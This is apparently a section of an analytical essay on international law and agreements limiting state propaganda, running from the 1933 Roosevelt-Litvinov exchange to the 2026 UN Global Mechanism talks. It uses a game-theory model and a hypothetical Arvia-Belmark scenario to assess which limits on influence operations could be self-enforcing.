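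When the United States recognised the Soviet government in November 1933, it wanted a promise about propaganda in return. In *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933), the Soviet foreign minister promised to refrain from "any act overt or covert liable in any way whatsoever to injure" American order or security. The promise also covered any organisation that the Soviet government helped to fund or controlled, even indirectly. Roosevelt promised the same, but only within the limits of the US Constitution and laws, which gave him little power over American newspapers.

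Within two years, the two governments were openly arguing about the promise. In the summer of 1935, the Communist International, which directed communist parties abroad, held a congress in Moscow that American communists attended. The United States protested, and the Soviet government replied that it had never accepted any obligations concerning the International, much as Arvia's foreign minister denied knowing of the marketing firm. The United States could do little about it short of breaking off relations.

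Under a treaty drawn up by the League of Nations, the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936), members had to stop broadcasts that incited people to acts "incompatible with the internal order or the security" of another member's territory. They also had to stop harmful statements that the broadcaster knew, or ought to have known, were incorrect. Several governments kept a right to retaliate. The Soviet delegation reserved "reciprocal measures" against improper broadcasts, and Belgium kept whatever right it already had to jam them. Spain, two months into a civil war, claimed the right to stop hostile propaganda "by all possible means" if the treaty's procedure proved too slow.

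Some of the most important broadcasting states did not join the treaty. Italy's delegates took a prominent part in the conference and then withdrew, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Influence of Radio* (1936). The United Nations Treaty Collection does not list Germany, Italy, Japan or the United States among the original parties. The treaty came into force in April 1938, seventeen months before the Second World War.

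The Soviet Union finally ratified the treaty in 1983 but reserved the right to take "any measures to preserve its interests", even against actions that didn't break the treaty. Five months later the *Patriot* printed the AIDS letter, which the treaty didn't cover because it appeared in a newspaper. Hungary, Mongolia and Afghanistan joined soon afterwards, while the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice that they were leaving. France said the treaty no longer seemed compatible with its 1982 broadcasting law. That law had ended the state's monopoly on broadcasting, and a government can't easily make promises for stations it doesn't run.

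Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) requires states to prohibit by law "any propaganda for war". Most states are parties, but the article doesn't cover influence operations that don't promote war, such as spreading rumours about rural hospitals. The United States ratified with a reservation that Article 20 doesn't require it to restrict speech protected by its Constitution, and several other democracies also made reservations. Russia has a law against public calls for aggressive war, but its state television still promoted the invasion of Ukraine.

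The UN General Assembly came closest to a general ban in a 1981 declaration on non-interference. It gave states a duty to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda" meant to interfere in another state's affairs, and a right and duty to combat "false or distorted news". The declaration isn't binding, and the United States and most of its allies voted against it. A clause against exploiting or distorting human rights issues to interfere in other states' affairs helps explain their opposition, because a government that jails its critics could use it against anyone who reported the jailings.

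### What the law forbids now

The main legal rule is non-intervention. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion and concerns something a state is entitled to decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy.

Arvia's campaign meets the first condition, because Belmark is entitled to choose its own government. Coercion is harder to establish. On one view, the rumours are dishonest persuasion, because Belmark's voters still decide for themselves. On another view, a large covert campaign can deceive voters so thoroughly that their choice is no longer free. Governments haven't agreed on this. New Zealand told a UN meeting in July 2026 that states agree coercive cyber operations break the rule, but that the threshold for coercion is "less settled", according to the transcript in the United Nations'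 *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

Governments also disagree about sovereignty. France and many others hold that a cyber operation can violate sovereignty without being coercive, for instance by causing damage or by interfering with "inherently governmental functions", as Costa Rica put it at the same meeting. Britain has argued since 2018 that no such separate rule exists. The disagreement matters less for propaganda than for hacking, because posts about hospitals neither damage anything nor stop officials from doing their work. Posts that gave voters the wrong election date would be a stronger case of interference.

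Many governments have not published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts only 37 states that have. The European Union counts more than 100 by including states covered by the joint positions of the EU and the African Union, but joint positions tend to leave out points on which members disagree.

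This uncertainty affects retaliation too. If Arvia's campaign was unlawful, Belmark may take countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that international law permits against a state that broke the law first. They have to be proportionate and aimed at getting the other state to comply, and a government that takes them against the wrong country breaks the law itself. If Arvia's campaign was lawful because it coerced nobody, Belmark can probably defend its invented pensioners the same way. That defense would be weaker if Belmark urged Arvian conscripts to mutiny, since support for armed subversion was part of what the court condemned in 1986.

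### Whether rules should cover content

Russia and China want rules on what they call information security, which includes the content of messages as well as the safety of computers. In 2011, together with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, they proposed a UN code of conduct under which states would cooperate to curb information that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability".

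The proposal responds to a real concern. American companies run most of the world's largest social media platforms, and the United States has a long history of covert propaganda and of funding foreign media. A government that fears an uprising may also consider a hostile news story more dangerous than a computer virus. Western governments object that such a rule could cover almost any independent newspaper. Dictators could use it to justify censorship at home and to demand that democracies silence exiles.

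At the July 2026 meeting, Portugal called state-sponsored disinformation a threat and accepted that governments may combat it by identifying "artificial behavior". It also insisted on the right to free expression across borders, including for people who write anonymously. The distinction between artificial behavior and anonymous speech is sensible, but a fake persona and a real person who hides their name can look the same from outside.

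Western governments sometimes restrict content too. In March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its member states, which Russian officials called censorship. The ban is much narrower than a duty to curb any information that might destabilise a government, but it makes it harder for European diplomats to argue that governments should never restrict foreign media.

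Russia has also made offers directly to the United States. In July 2017 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, proposed in Washington that the two countries promise not to interfere in each other's domestic politics, BuzzFeed News reported later that year. American officials rejected the proposal. They didn't trust a government that still denied having interfered in 2016, and they thought the deal would require the United States to stop promoting democracy in Russia.

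In September 2020 Vladimir Putin publicly offered to exchange guarantees of non-interference with the United States, including in elections. He also proposed regular talks, permanent communication channels, and an agreement to prevent incidents in the "information space", modelled on a 1972 agreement about incidents between American and Soviet ships. The following month the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers with cyberattacks, including one on the 2018 Winter Olympics. John Demers, the official in charge of national security cases, called Putin's offer "dishonest rhetoric and cynical and cheap propaganda".

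The Americans had good reason to refuse the guarantees. Russia could have kept denying its operations while using the agreement to object to every American grant to a Russian newspaper. The communication channels were a better offer, because they would have been useful even if Putin was lying about the rest. The two governments held expert talks on cyber security in 2021, which ended after Russia invaded Ukraine.

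### The UN talks

UN members have discussed state behaviour in cyberspace for more than twenty years. In 2021 a group of experts from 25 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, noted a worrying increase in covert information campaigns by states and called them "potentially escalatory". The UN talks have produced eleven voluntary norms on subjects such as critical infrastructure and emergency response teams, but none of them forbids covert propaganda.

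A UN working group open to all member states finished its final report in July 2025. The report reaffirmed that international law applies in cyberspace but did not explicitly mention the laws of war. A year later, Switzerland expressed regret at this omission on behalf of 33 states. The General Assembly endorsed the report and the creation of a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The forum holds a plenary every year and a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

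States still disagree over content now that the talks are permanent. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* finds that the old split over new binding rules has moved into the new forum. Decisions there require consensus, so in practice any state can block one. States couldn't agree on the agenda at the opening session in March 2026. Russia and Iran wanted the wording of one item changed, and the EU and Canada refused, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*.

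Delegates to the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security adopted the agenda without objection in July. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, lists disinformation among their main concerns. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAIIS, a Russian information security association that supports a new UN convention. South Korea and Israel said existing law was enough. Ukraine used its right of reply to call a Russian speech from the day before disinformation.

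Some small states want to postpone negotiating limits. Kiribati, which has about 120,000 people and had sent three delegates, said it had "no capacity to deter and no capacity to retaliate", so international law was its only defence. But it asked for patience over a new treaty, because three years of negotiating the UN's cybercrime convention had taken up nearly all its delegation's time. Kiribati could gain some capacity to retaliate by hiring a contractor with cheap AI, but it would still lack the lawyers it needs to negotiate limits on retaliation.

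The forum's two working groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. Both focus on protecting critical infrastructure, one by discussing threats and the other by helping states improve their defences. A general agreement on propaganda therefore looks unlikely for some years.

### When a limit enforces itself

No court or police force can make Arvia keep a promise, so it will keep one only if it would lose more than it gained by cheating. The repeated game can show when this is true. With the original payoffs, each government gets 3 points a round when both hold back and 1 when both attack, and a government that attacks while its rival holds back gets 5. Suppose the two governments agree to hold back, and the agreement ends for good once either catches the other cheating.

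Cheating gains Arvia 2 points at once. If Belmark catches it, Arvia loses 2 points in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. Let p be the chance that Belmark catches the cheating, and w the weight Arvia gives the next round relative to the current one. All the later rounds together then have a weight of w + w² + w³ + … = w ÷ (1 − w), and the agreement holds if

2 ≤ p × 2 × w ÷ (1 − w), or w ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + p).

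This assumes that neither side makes false accusations. The last column of the table shows what happens if AI saves each government 1 point per attack, so that a government gains 3 points by cheating and loses only 1 point a round if the agreement collapses.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Weight needed on the next round | Weight needed if AI saves 1 point per attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.50 | 0.75 |
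| One time in four | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| One time in ten | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Suppose again that Arvia's ministers care half as much about what happens in a year as about what happens today. If a round lasts a month, they give the next one a weight of 0.94. That keeps them honest at the original payoffs even if Belmark catches only one cheat in ten, but with the saving from AI, Belmark has to catch about one in five. If a round lasts five months, the weight drops to 0.75, and Belmark has to catch about one cheat in three at the original payoffs and every one with the saving from AI. A minister who expects to lose office in the spring may give the future even less weight.

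To catch a cheat, a state must identify the government responsible, which is harder than finding fake accounts. The EU's diplomatic service did so in 35 per cent of cases in 2025. If Belmark found half of Arvia's campaigns and matched that rate, it would catch about one in six, and the required weight would be 0.85.

A single false accusation would end the agreement for good. The governments could agree to suspend it for a few months instead, but a shorter punishment deters less, so both would need to be more patient or better at detecting violations.

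A general ban on hostile propaganda would be hard to enforce, because each side would miss many breaches and the two would argue over whether the rest were breaches at all. The agreements between North and South Korea to stop loudspeaker broadcasts at their border worked better while they lasted, because anyone nearby could hear a violation and nobody had to judge whether the broadcasts were true.

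### Limits that might hold

A ban on tampering with vote counts is the easiest limit to defend. Legal advisers to the American and British governments said in 2016 and 2018 that manipulating another country's election results would break the non-intervention rule. A ban wouldn't restrict anyone's speech, and a country that keeps paper ballots can check for tampering by recounting them, though a recount won't show who altered the figures. Most governments that hold elections also have an interest in such a ban, but it wouldn't stop operations that spread rumours, such as those about hospitals.

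A ban on **impersonating leaders in a crisis** would address one of the most dangerous kinds of propaganda. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. In June 2023 hackers made Russian stations near the Ukrainian border broadcast a fake address in which Putin declared martial law. Both governments quickly denied that the speeches were real, so this kind of breach is easy to detect, although the culprit may be hard to find. Even enemies need to know when the other side's leader is really speaking, or they can't arrange a ceasefire. The rule would have to apply only to governments, or it would ban satire. A third country could also easily wreck the agreement by faking one leader's voice and planting evidence against the other side.

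**Health disinformation** is harder to limit by agreement. In its published legal position, New Zealand says that a long, coordinated disinformation campaign that seriously undermines a country's response to a pandemic could be unlawful intervention. But governments often disagree in good faith about medicine, and a ban on false claims could protect a bad vaccine from criticism. A better rule would forbid governments to use hidden identities to discourage treatment or vaccination during an epidemic, whether or not the claims were true.

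Even that rule might not be self-enforcing. The Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines put Filipinos most at risk, so neither the United States nor China would have suffered most if an agreement between them had collapsed. The United States had already made a narrower, unilateral promise in 2014, when the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programmes as cover. A fake programme in Pakistan during the hunt for Osama bin Laden had damaged trust in real ones. The Pentagon's campaign six years later did not break that promise, which applied only to the CIA and did not cover propaganda.

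Arvia and Belmark could also agree that **a person must decide before any retaliation**. Neither could inspect the other's procedures, though a reply within minutes would be suspicious. The lack of inspection matters less here than for most limits because the rule also protects the government that follows it from its own software's mistakes, so Belmark would have good reason to keep it even if Arvia cheated. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents similarly agreed, without a way to check, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

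**Hotlines** require the least trust. The UN already has a global directory of officials to contact about cyber incidents, which Russia wants to improve. In October 2016, the United States warned Moscow against interfering with the election through a channel set up three years earlier for such incidents. The warning's effect is uncertain, like that of the others that autumn, but the Russians knew who had sent it. In 1988, American and Soviet information officials opened a fax link for complaints about false stories. If Belmark's intelligence chief could phone his counterpart in Arvia about the marketing firm, the counterpart might well lie, but Arvia's government could also quietly shut the firm down without admitting anything, which is harder after a public accusation.

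### Rules without an agreement

A government can also limit its own operations without waiting for its rivals. In October 2021, ten months after Facebook removed the network linked to people in the French military, France published a doctrine for military influence operations online. It allows the armed forces to detect and counter hostile propaganda and to deceive an enemy during operations abroad. The defence minister, Florence Parly, said the armed forces would not run such operations inside France or try to destabilise a foreign state, for example by targeting its elections.

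Outsiders can't check whether France keeps these promises, and the doctrine covers the armed forces, not every French intelligence service. It still has some value, because a French officer can cite it when refusing an order, and journalists can hold ministers to it if they find another network of fake accounts. It also gives other governments some idea of what France considers off-limits. Belmark's fake conscripts would be a doubtful case under the doctrine because they are meant to weaken another state's army in peacetime.

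The EU has concentrated on making foreign operations harder to run. It uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" for behaviour that is deliberate, coordinated and manipulative but "mostly non-illegal". This definition depends on how operators behave rather than whether their claims are true, so in principle it avoids the main objection to the Russian and Chinese code. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for Russian destabilisation abroad, including information manipulation, and it sanctioned the first people and organisations under it that December. Its Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections.

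None of these measures requires Russia to agree to anything or keep a promise. They do require European investigators to identify manipulation accurately, and a careless regulator could treat an unpopular domestic movement as a foreign operation. Unlike the French doctrine, they don't limit how European governments try to influence audiences in other countries.

The AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic both ban the use of their models for covert influence operations, and close accounts they catch running them. When Anthropic relaxed some of its restrictions for selected government agencies in 2024, it kept the ban on disinformation campaigns. In a narrow sense, these bans are easier to enforce than a treaty, because a company can read its customers' requests and cut them off without having to prove a violation to the UN.

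But these bans can't stop campaigns from using Chinese open-weight models, as the most automated campaigns of 2026 did. If Belmark's cabinet wanted to retaliate with its own campaign, it would face the same rules. It would have to break its supplier's terms, build its own model, or run its fake pensioner personas on a model that a rival power had released for free.
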